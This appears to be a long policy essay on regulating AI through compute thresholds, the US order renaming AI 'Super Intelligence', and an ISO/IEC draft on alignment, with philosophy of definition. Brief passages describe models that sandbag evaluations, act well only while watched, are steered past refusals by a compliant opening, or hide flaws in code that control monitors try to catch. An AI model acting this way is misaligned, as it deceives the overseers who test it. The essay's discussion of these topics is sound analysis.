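Training compute would be hard for developers to manipulate. A developer might deliberately make its model do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, but cutting compute while using the same methods produces a weaker model. Compute is also expensive, which keeps most small organisations out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing for the final training run would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for the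 newer H100 chip.

Later defences of compute thresholds are modest. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says lawmakers use compute mainly because it is an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes thresholds for pausing AI development, calls compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk and recommends that an expert panel revise the limits regularly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any useful threshold as a compromise between the property that deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure.

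Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as a first filter. They compare it to the EU's rule for online platforms, which requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. A high user count is a reason to examine a platform, even though it doesn't show that the platform is harmful. Similarly, crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards a model needs.

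### From arithmetic to danger

Heim and Koessler defend using training compute to pick out models, but they call it a "very crude proxy for risk" because three imperfect links connect compute to risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Lower loss tends to go with better performance at useful tasks. Better performance tends to bring more risk, though the amount also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well everyone else can defend against them.

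Compute can be weakly related to risk even if each link between them is fairly strong. Suppose each of the three links has a correlation of 0.8 and compute affects risk in no other way. In a simple linear model, the correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so differences in compute account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

The evidence is strongest for the link between training compute and loss. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which outside experts including Heim wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, presents data on 231 language models. Larger training runs generally reached lower loss. Compute also gives some idea of a model's average performance over many tasks, but Erben and colleagues don't consider it a reliable predictor of performance at any single task. This is a problem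 for regulators, who worry most about particular tasks, such as helping someone grow a dangerous virus.

AI 800-1, NIST's draft on misuse, similarly concedes that compute, training data and the number of parameters are useful rules of thumb in some cases, but have "limited precision and an uncertain relationship" to a model's capabilities and potential for misuse. It still uses the number of parameters to decide which models it covers.

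Sara Hooker went further in 2024, arguing that the link from compute to risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler replied that this criticism lacked nuance about what regulators use thresholds for, since a filter can be crude if a better test follows it. This is a fair answer to the uncertainty but a weaker one to the rapid change, because the better test never examines the dangerous models that the filter misses, and their number could grow each year.

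### How quickly does a threshold go out of date?

The cost of using AI to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI. For example, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and had fallen to 0.04 cents within 18 months. The much-quoted 13-fold figure doesn't show whether training compute is a sound way to pick out the models that matter. A company can lower the cost of using a model with cheaper chips or a smaller profit margin, and neither changes how much compute went into training it.

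Estimates of how fast the cost of using models is falling vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) adjusted posted prices for model quality and found that they only roughly halved in a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models that reason at length use more tokens.

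For training, Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy before researchers can follow a long trend.

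Some other estimates are higher than Ho's and some are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an earlier Epoch estimate that the compute requirement halves about every eight months, and a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it falls fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, then averages the trends using subjective weights.

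If the compute needed to reach a capability starts at C FLOP and falls by a factor of g each year, it is C / g^t FLOP after t years. The table applies this formula to a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall | Compute needed in August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier Epoch figure | 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 6.3 × 10^23 |
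| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 10^23 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 400, but on all of them a model with the same capability would now fall well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. On Ho's best guess, it would be at 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. A fixed compute threshold therefore can't represent a fixed level of danger for long. The trend is easier to believe given that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, which is five years older, and does substantially better on a test of general knowledge.

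However, the biggest developers may gain most from better methods. In an experiment Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in a training run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The experiment used far less compute than modern training runs, so the pattern may not continue. If it does, small laboratories will find it hard to catch up through better methods alone, and compute will remain a decent guide to who leads.

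### Abilities that the count leaves out

Distilling a small model from a large one can save a lot of compute in one step. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. If a developer did the same with a model trained on 10^26 FLOP, the smaller model would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, and the Commission doesn't count the larger model's training. Today's developers may not be able to keep as much capability with so little compute, because the model DistilBERT was distilled from was tiny by current standards and did far fewer things.

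Post-training, the further training that follows the main run, has also become more important. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. But they advised regulators to count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. In 2025 Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting all the computation that directly updates the final model unless there was a clear reason to exclude it. They acknowledged that they would probably have advised differently a year earlier.

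According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have put the older model first. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly 100 times as large as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the trend. Epoch considered the drop in compute temporary and expected GPT-6, which OpenAI has since released, to take more than GPT-4.5.

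The compute a model uses while answering doesn't count towards any of the thresholds, though it can change what the model achieves. An attacker who can check each answer and pay for fifty tries is much more likely to succeed than one who can pay for only one, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

Heim and Koessler expected such gains to have limits. Some of the techniques work better on larger models, so a small model should still trail a large one when both get every available improvement. This is a good reason to use compute to rank models built at about the same time, but it doesn't help a regulator determine whether the small model is dangerous.

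Specialised biological models, such as those that predict protein structures, generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and their abilities depend much more on the quality of their data. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for these models. A threshold low enough to include the dangerous ones could also cover a great many laboratories, and researchers had little evidence that more compute made the models riskier. In the EU, a model that only predicts protein structures is excluded whatever its compute, because it isn't general-purpose.

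### How many models cross the thresholds?

Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and mentions 22 more that might have. The list seems to run to about the middle of 2025. Only two of the models have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch marks as speculative).

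Developers can easily measure the compute they use, but outsiders can't. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision. It estimated compute for many of the others from benchmark scores, and when it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders testing how well compute predicts capability therefore have to be careful, because some of the compute figures were themselves estimated from capability.

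*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts rapid growth in the number of models trained with large amounts of compute. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26. It estimated that 23 models were above 10^25 at the end of 2024, close to Epoch's count of 24, and its growth rates imply about 45 by the end of 2025 and 77 by the end of 2026.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030 (61 in a conservative scenario and 528 in an aggressive one). It counts only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or the best of their time, and counts each main training run once. The main forecast assumes that the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year. Epoch made it before GPT-5 came out, and if other developers follow OpenAI's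 example, fewer models will cross the threshold.

Under either forecast, a threshold of 10^25 will soon include many models that are far from the most advanced. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the top 10 to 20 models. On Epoch's list, this would have cut the number of models above the threshold from 33 to two. But if 81 models exceed the new threshold by the end of 2028, the Commission would have to raise it again.

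Erben and colleagues also suggest a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok-3 as the largest, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25, and six models on Epoch's list have estimates above that. One is Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out more than a year later and was considerably more capable, would fall below the threshold at 3.4 × 10^25. The two models' estimates are close enough that errors could account for the difference, but that uncertainty is also a problem if a company's legal duties depend on the estimates.

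A regulator concerned with how dangerous models are, rather than how they rank, would have to lower the threshold instead. Ho's best guess is that it would have had to fall to 10^23 by August 2026 to keep up with the capability in the earlier example. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above that level. The same threshold can therefore be too low for identifying the leading models and too high for identifying dangerous ones, and no single number will solve both problems.

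### What else could regulators measure?

Heim and Koessler considered several alternatives to training compute. Estimating the risk itself is the most direct, but there is little history to draw from and there are far too many ways for things to go wrong. Capability evaluations are more closely related to risk than compute is, but they are difficult, expensive and possible only once a model exists. Parameters are easy to count, but a developer can remove some after training without making the model much weaker.

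"Effective compute" is meant to account for better methods by multiplying the compute a developer used by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If methods have become ten times as efficient in a year, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 10^26. But the multiplier is hard to estimate. With Ho's range of 2 to 50, that run could count as anything from 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, so nobody could be sure whether it was above California's threshold. Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use the measure yet.

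The Joint Research Centre has commissioned work on other criteria for the EU. One study proposes combining the results of existing benchmarks into a single measure of general capability and setting a threshold on it. This measure is closer to the AI Act's definition than compute is, but it has the usual weaknesses of benchmarks, and a company could try to score badly to stay below the threshold.

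The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. Some risks grow with use. A slight bias against certain job applicants matters much more in a model that screens millions of them than in one that screens a hundred. But officials can't count users before a release, and a model that helps people make weapons could cause serious harm with only one user. Reach would be a useful second way to classify a model as posing systemic risk, which is roughly how the Act already treats it, but it could not serve as an early warning.

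### Does the EU's presumption answer the critics?

European officials can answer much of this criticism by pointing to the law, which lets a company contest the presumption and lets the Commission change the compute threshold or designate a model that falls below it. Erben and colleagues make the same point when they write that classification by compute "does not need to be perfect".

The Commission hadn't changed the compute threshold by late July 2026, although Erben and colleagues had recommended in 2025 raising it tenfold and reviewing it twice a year. It is less clear whether any company has rebutted the presumption, or whether the Commission has designated a model below the threshold.

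The reply works better for models that the threshold wrongly includes than for those it wrongly excludes. A company with an unremarkable model above 10^25 has good reason to tell the Commission. The Act requires the developer of any model with high-impact capabilities to notify the Commission, whatever the model's compute. But the Commission's guidelines tie that duty to compute figures for now, so officials may have to find a leading model below the threshold some other way. Erben and colleagues suggest that officials look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. That could work after release, when anyone can test the model, but it would lose the advantage of compute as an early measure.

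Changing the threshold is also hard because the reasons for changing it can conflict. The Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of such reasons, but Heim and Koessler point out that these have different effects. Better algorithms make a given amount of compute more powerful, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper hardware doesn't change what 10^25 operations can produce, but it lets more companies afford them, which is a reason to raise the threshold if officials can't supervise everyone. Raising it fits the Act's wording better, since the Act defines the category by comparison with the most advanced models, but it would also remove some models from the category even though their dangers haven't changed.

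None of this applies to the California and New York laws, which use 10^26 as part of the definition of a frontier model, not as evidence that a model is one. A developer therefore has no presumption to rebut. The criticisms of compute apply fully to those laws, although their higher threshold means that they affect fewer companies for now.

### Are developers training to stay below the threshold?

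Erben and colleagues expect thresholds to push developers towards methods that use less compute, or that use it in ways the rules don't count. In one of their examples, model merging, a developer combines two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total could come to 1.2 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold, even though the merged model isn't twice as capable. A developer might avoid merging just to stay below the threshold.

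The rules for what counts as training compute can matter even more. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and learning from it took about 10^11 FLOP. If a developer trained a chatbot in the same proportions, the total could be 10^25 FLOP with the self-play included or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP without it. Erben and colleagues would include it, because the games depend on the model in training and are of little use for training another. But they warn that each new definition of what counts gives developers a reason to design their training to avoid it.

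These predictions about incentives don't establish that any developer has acted on those incentives. GPT-5 isn't good evidence of avoidance, because Epoch attributes its lower compute to OpenAI getting better results from post-training. A model that falls just short of 10^25 FLOP isn't suspicious either. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but Meta also trained a 405-billion-parameter version with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which a company trying to stay under the threshold would be unlikely to do.

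Public data are too rough to show whether models cluster just below 10^25 FLOP and leave a gap just above it, a pattern economists look for in incomes around a tax threshold. With an error of a factor of 2.2 either way, a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP could appear anywhere from about 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25, which would blur any cluster. The Commission is better placed to check, since the AI Act requires most makers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and supply the figures on request.

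## What happens when officials define a word that researchers already use?

The AI industry used "frontier model" loosely before lawmakers defined it with a numerical threshold. But researchers had been defining and debating "superintelligence" and "alignment" for years before officials adopted the words. The White House now applies "super intelligence" to all AI, including software that no researcher would call superintelligent. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, has drafted a description of alignment that does not address the main disputes about it.

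### The order and its definition

President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Statutes keep the old term, and agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

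The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever already counts as artificial intelligence under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That section covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A spam filter qualifies, since it predicts whether a message is junk and decides where to put it. So the new term covers the same systems as the old one. In *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for the privacy association IAPP, Dickey calls the immediate change "linguistic".

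A government can rename a technology without doing much harm if the new word has no existing meaning, since readers then need only a glossary. "Artificial intelligence" was itself one person's choice. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces it to John McCarthy's 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. But the US order renamed AI "superintelligence", a word that already meant something else.

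### What researchers mean by superintelligence

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Most researchers now start from the definition in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014): an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom pointed out that a chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it is good only at chess.

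This definition is also vague. It doesn't specify how large the margin must be or which domains count, so people could disagree about a model that beat every mathematician but couldn't run a shop. They would still agree about most cases, including the spam filter.

Researchers need the word "superintelligence" mainly to argue that people may be unable to control a system that outthinks them at everything. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), a Newsweek report of 6 December, quotes a recent version of this argument from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Wang finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people "in every field". The federal definition also covers spam filters, so Wang's warning would apply to them too if the word were read that way.

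The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, depends on the same argument. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would separately pause the development of advanced AI. The precursor traits extend the ban beyond Bostrom's definition, and the magazine objects that they would extend it to models already in use. The bill still treats superintelligence as a special and dangerous kind of AI, whereas the order makes it another name for AI in general. An official who reads that Congress may "ban super intelligence" therefore has to work out which meaning the writer intended.

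Spelling helps readers a little, because the industry usually writes one word and the order uses two capitalised ones, but nobody can hear the difference in a speech or a hearing.

### Why the White House changed the word

The White House says the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. In its fact sheet, it objects that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking. That objection has some historical basis, since McCarthy's proposal did describe machines that would "simulate" intelligence. Trump gave a simpler reason at the United Nations in September, saying that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

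Trump then put "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence" to a vote on Truth Social. Stanciuc reports that the first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes and that the order cites no other consultation. Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Both explanations could be true. If the aim was to calm people, though, the word was an odd choice, because the people calling for restraint already used it for what they fear most.

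The official reason for the new name also doesn't fit the official definition. The passage of the order that Giella quotes says that "today's frontier systems" do far more than imitate human intelligence. That may well be right about the best models, but section 9401(3) covers every system that makes predictions, and the achievements of a few leading models are no reason to call the rest super. Trump said on 4 December that the new name is "a much more accurate term". It is false as a description of everything the statute covers, and if it is only a stipulation, it can't be accurate or inaccurate.

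### Superintelligence in the 1960s

*SI measurement and evaluation*, an existing NIST web page reworded under the rule, describes "a long history of SI measurement and evaluation activities" that began in the late 1960s with systems for identifying fingerprints. NIST has since evaluated "thousands of SI systems". This is correct under the order's definition, because a fingerprint system predicts whether two prints come from the same finger. Under Bostrom's definition, it would mean that NIST was testing superintelligent machines only a few years after Good first speculated about them.

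The same page describes Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) as a super intelligence evaluation programme that NIST announced in July 2024. ARIA's pilot tested a meal planner with eight questions about hamburgers and hot dogs.

The edit seems to have replaced the term and left the rest of the page unchanged. The page still refers to the future work of "the new US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute", which was renamed in June 2025. Its news headlines and programme names still contain "AI". NIST has at least been open about the process. Wiley noted in early October that the agency had posted a statement saying it was working to bring the new term into its communications.

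"SI" is an especially awkward abbreviation for this agency. NIST maintains the country's measurement standards, where SI means the International System of Units, which includes the metre and the kilogram. The page now includes a promise to advance "the measurement science for SI" and a mention of forums for "SI metrology research", both of which a physicist would assume were about units.

The new term also appears in NIST's technical drafts, including November's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. That draft is about uplift, which testers can measure with ordinary chatbots, but someone who knows only the research meaning of the term might expect guidance on machines that surpass humans.

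A separate federal vocabulary also causes problems because NIST and the standards bodies borrow each other's definitions, and ISO/IEC's still use "AI system". Wiley warns of possible trouble if federal terms diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. For now, readers can take "SI" in federal documents to mean "AI", but only if they know about the order and only while the two terms cover the same things.

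### Who uses the new term?

*State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal State Department cable that extends the change beyond websites and reports to emails, speeches and official titles, but preserves legal language and historical records.

Giella found that officials had mostly complied by early December but that many pages mixed the terms. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. This is weak evidence of resistance, because researchers had presumably named their projects before anyone told them to stop using the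 word, and renaming a project such as "AI-extended Interfacial Separations" would spoil its acronym, AXIS.

The officials who have openly refused the new term are outside the federal executive branch. Giella reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on 30 September telling California's agencies to keep the old term, whatever "rebranded or different terminology" federal officials adopt. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promised that Congress would not call AI "SI" either, except for a frontier language model that has reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or is close to it. That exception is roughly what researchers mean by superintelligence, though slightly looser.

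A company that sells the same software to the US federal government and the state of California may therefore describe it as SI on one form and AI on another. Dickey expects that organisations will have to work with both vocabularies, and warns that the terms may not refer to the same systems in every legal setting.

### The definition still to come

The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of Super Intelligence for legislation, including any changes to the statutory definition of AI. No proposal seems to be public yet, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately. Giella's report, from a week after that deadline, still gives the definition from title 15.

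The definition he proposes matters more than the renaming did. If "Super Intelligence" (SI) covers everything AI covers now, Congress could replace one term with the other throughout the US Code, which would be tedious but wouldn't change any programme's scope. Reserving SI for the most capable models would fit the White House's stated reason much better, but SI would then be a subset of AI. Every agency that had replaced one term with the other would have to go back and decide which it meant, and NIST's fingerprint systems would presumably be called AI again.

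The research meaning would suit a statute that funds current work poorly. Wiley lists laws that a new definition might affect, including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and the provisions that authorise NIST's work on AI standards. If those provisions covered only machines that greatly exceed humans at nearly everything, NIST might have no authority to set standards for any existing system.

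### How the ISO/IEC draft describes alignment

Anyone who knows about the order can see that a federal document uses "SI" in an unusual way. A change in meaning is harder to notice when a document keeps a familiar word but gives it a different scope. ISO/IEC's draft amendment, which is apparently still unpublished, does this with "AI alignment". It describes alignment as the effort to ensure that the "use and outcomes" of an AI system are aligned with human values and expectations, and with "human-centric objectives". This includes safety alignment, which is meant "to implement safeguards within the AI system and its use".

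SC 42 would add the passage to clause 5.18, an explanatory clause on the societal impact of AI, rather than to the draft's numbered definitions, so the committee may have intended only a brief introduction. It would make a poor definition because it explains alignment as making things "aligned". People who want an official meaning for alignment will probably still quote it, since the vocabulary contains no other.

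Researchers have several competing definitions of alignment. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, proposed a narrow one in *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), usually called intent alignment. An AI is aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In Christiano's example, an AI that buys apples because it thinks H likes them is aligned even though H prefers oranges. He wanted to separate the problem of getting an AI to try to do what H wants from the problem of making it competent, since better technology may make an AI more competent without changing what it tries to do.

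Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) defines a broader notion, impact alignment. An AI is impact aligned if, for whatever reason, it doesn't take actions that people would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic.

The table applies these definitions to four cases. In the table, a system counts as aligned under the ISO/IEC wording if its use and outcomes match people's values and expectations.

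| Case | ISO/IEC draft | Intent alignment | Impact alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A hospital assistant tries to help but misreads a dose, and a patient falls ill | No | Yes | No |
| A chatbot writes scam emails exactly as a fraudster asks | No | Yes, with the fraudster | No |
| A model has a harmful goal of its own but behaves well while people are watching | Yes, so far | No | Yes, so far |
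| A landlord's agent persuades a tenant to pay the highest legal rent | Depends on whose values count | Yes, with the landlord | Depends on who judges |

### The model's aims or its effects?

The ISO/IEC wording is based on effects, and there is a reasonable case for that. Product standards are usually based on what happens when people use a product, such as a kettle or a car. Nobody can reliably measure a model's aims, and some people doubt that models have any. An auditor can count wrong doses but would have little evidence for certifying that a model was "trying" to help. Because the wording includes "use", it also covers people who use a model to commit fraud, which intent alignment does not address.

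The model in the table's third row illustrates the case against it. Much alignment research is about systems that behave well in tests for the wrong reasons and might stop doing so when the stakes or supervision change. A standard based only on outcomes can't distinguish such a model from a trustworthy one until something goes wrong. NIST and its foreign counterparts already advise testers to watch for models that behave differently when there are signs that they are being evaluated. The ISO/IEC description doesn't indicate that this behavior is relevant to alignment.

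### Whose values?

Intent alignment means aligning an AI with its operator's intentions, which is clear but rather uncomfortable. The ISO/IEC draft uses "humans", which sounds more generous but doesn't help when humans disagree, as the landlord and the tenant do. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) treats this as a central problem. Gabriel distinguishes aligning an AI with a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, which can all differ even for one person. A smoker may ask for cigarettes and prefer them, but be better off without them. The differences between people are larger, and Gabriel argues for seeking fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse.

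The draft joins "values" to "expectations", though the two often differ. Applicants from a poor district may expect a bank to reject them because it always has. A lending model that keeps rejecting them meets their expectations but violates their sense of fairness. The phrase "human-centric objectives" doesn't resolve this conflict, since the bank's profits and the applicants' mortgages are both human objectives.

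A committee could have acknowledged the question in one sentence, for instance by requiring anyone who claims alignment to state with whom. That would not have meant settling moral philosophy, which a committee might reasonably consider outside the scope of a vocabulary.

### Safeguards and alignment

The sentence on safety alignment departs furthest from research usage. Researchers mostly use "safety alignment" for training that makes a chatbot refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that such training mainly changed the first few tokens of a model's answer, so an attacker who supplied a compliant opening could often get the model to continue. The training had added a safeguard but had done little to change what the model would write after that opening.

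The draft's version is broader still, because it includes safeguards in the system's "use", such as a filter on its outputs or a person who checks its work. Some researchers study these precautions under the name AI control, because they don't want to rely on alignment. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues assumed that a capable model might deliberately insert hidden flaws into code. They tested ways to catch these flaws using a weaker, trusted model and a limited amount of human checking. Under the ISO/IEC wording, the safeguards that these researchers think a company needs if alignment has failed are a kind of alignment.

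A company that distrusted its own model could therefore add monitors and truthfully report that it had carried out "safety alignment". A customer who knew the term from research would think the company had trained the model to be safe.

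## Do official definitions settle, obscure or distort open scientific questions?

No official definition has yet settled a factual dispute about AI. Some have made disputes harder to see because they use one word for several different measurements. It is much less clear whether any definition has changed what companies build or what researchers study, since hardly anyone has studied this.

### What would count as evidence?

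A definition settles a question if it ends a dispute about a fact. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether their company red-teamed a chatbot, because one is thinking of outside testers and the other of an automated run. Once they notice this, they agree about everything that happened. A definition can end that argument, which was only about a word, but it can't resolve a disagreement about whether the chatbot would help a poisoner.

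A definition obscures a scientific question when one word covers different measurements, as "capability" does in NIST's publications, or when people treat the definition as answering a question that is still open. A company would make this second mistake if it told customers that its model was safe because training took less than 10^25 FLOP.

A definition distorts a question if it changes what people build, test or publish. "Distort" suggests harm, but the change could be an improvement. Many critics of the industry would welcome it if CISA's definition of red-teaming persuaded companies to hire outside testers. It is also hard to show that a definition caused a change. A law that requires companies to test their models will lead to more testing however it defines "test". Anyone who attributes the change to the definition needs some idea of what companies would have done if the same law had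 defined the term differently.

### Carnap on replacing vague concepts

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that people should often replace a vague concept instead of arguing about what it really means. He called this explication, which he described in a 1950 passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, he wanted the new concept to be exact, simple, fruitful and reasonably similar to the old one. A fruitful concept is one that scientists can use to state laws or connect to theories that already work. The new concept doesn't have to cover the same things as the old one. For example, biologists stopped counting whales as fish because a category without whales was more useful to them.

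Carnap's work on the word "confirm" shows how a definition can end an argument. Scientists who say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H may mean either of two things:

- H is now likely: P(H | E), the probability of H given the evidence, is above some chosen level, such as 95%.
- H is likelier than before: P(H | E) > P(H).

In Kaur's red-teaming arithmetic, for example, 10,000 harmless answers raise confidence that a model's risk is acceptable only from 50% to about 51% if failures are rare enough. The test makes it more likely that the model is safe, but nowhere near 95% likely. A developer who announces that the test "confirmed" the model's safety and a critic who denies it could both be right, because "confirmed" can mean either "made more likely" or "made very likely". The philosopher Carl Hempel found that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every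 statement confirms every other. That absurd result disappears once the two meanings are separated.

Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is ambiguous. His reply works well for "confirm" but less well for "dangerous model", because people who ask whether a model is dangerous want to know what it could help someone do, not how much compute was used to train it. A compute threshold is exact and simple, but not very fruitful, because compute is a poor guide to particular dangerous abilities. The 2023 executive order's definition of red-teaming is close to ordinary usage but too loose to distinguish red-teaming from other tests.

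A vague concept can be made precise in different ways for different purposes, and none of them has to be the correct one. On this view, the EU and California can use different numerical thresholds to identify leading models without either being mistaken. Problems arise when someone applies evidence about one category to the other.

### Bridgman on defining a concept by its measurement

The physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to work out what it meant to assign them a value. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". We can measure a house by laying a rod along it repeatedly, but we have to calculate the distance to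 a star from light. Bridgman held that these are strictly two concepts of length and should have different names.

Bridgman allowed scientists to use one name for what two procedures measure if both give the same results wherever both are possible. AI testers could apply that check. NIST's pilot, for instance, scored applications on a single risk scale in three ways, and the results differed. By this rule, those scores shouldn't share a name until someone explains the difference.

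Hempel objected that Bridgman's view would multiply concepts without end. If testers measure "scientific reasoning" with five benchmarks, three scoring rules and four elicitation budgets, then under that view they have 60 concepts of scientific reasoning, and a new benchmark adds twelve more. Science aims to explain many observations with few concepts, which is impossible if each procedure has its own concept. The view also makes every measurement valid by definition, and defining reasoning by a benchmark score has the same problem. Bridgman later conceded that his statement went too far when taken out of context.

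Bridgman's idea had its greatest influence on psychology. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, measured a rat's hunger by the time since its last meal. This is easy to record, but a sick rat may have no appetite after a day without food. Other psychologists used Bridgman's view to attack colleagues who relied on people's reports of their own experience. A theory of definition seems to have affected what scientists were willing to study, though it probably strengthened an existing trend, since behaviourists had rejected such reports before Bridgman's book appeared. By the 1950s psychologists had begun to use several measures for one concept and to treat each as provisional.

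### Chang on thermometers

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, wrote *Inventing Temperature* (2004) about how scientists measured temperature before they knew what it was. He explains the difficulty in an interview, The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, you would plot its volume against the true temperature, but that requires a thermometer you already trust. A good theory of heat would also work, but physicists needed thermometers to develop one.

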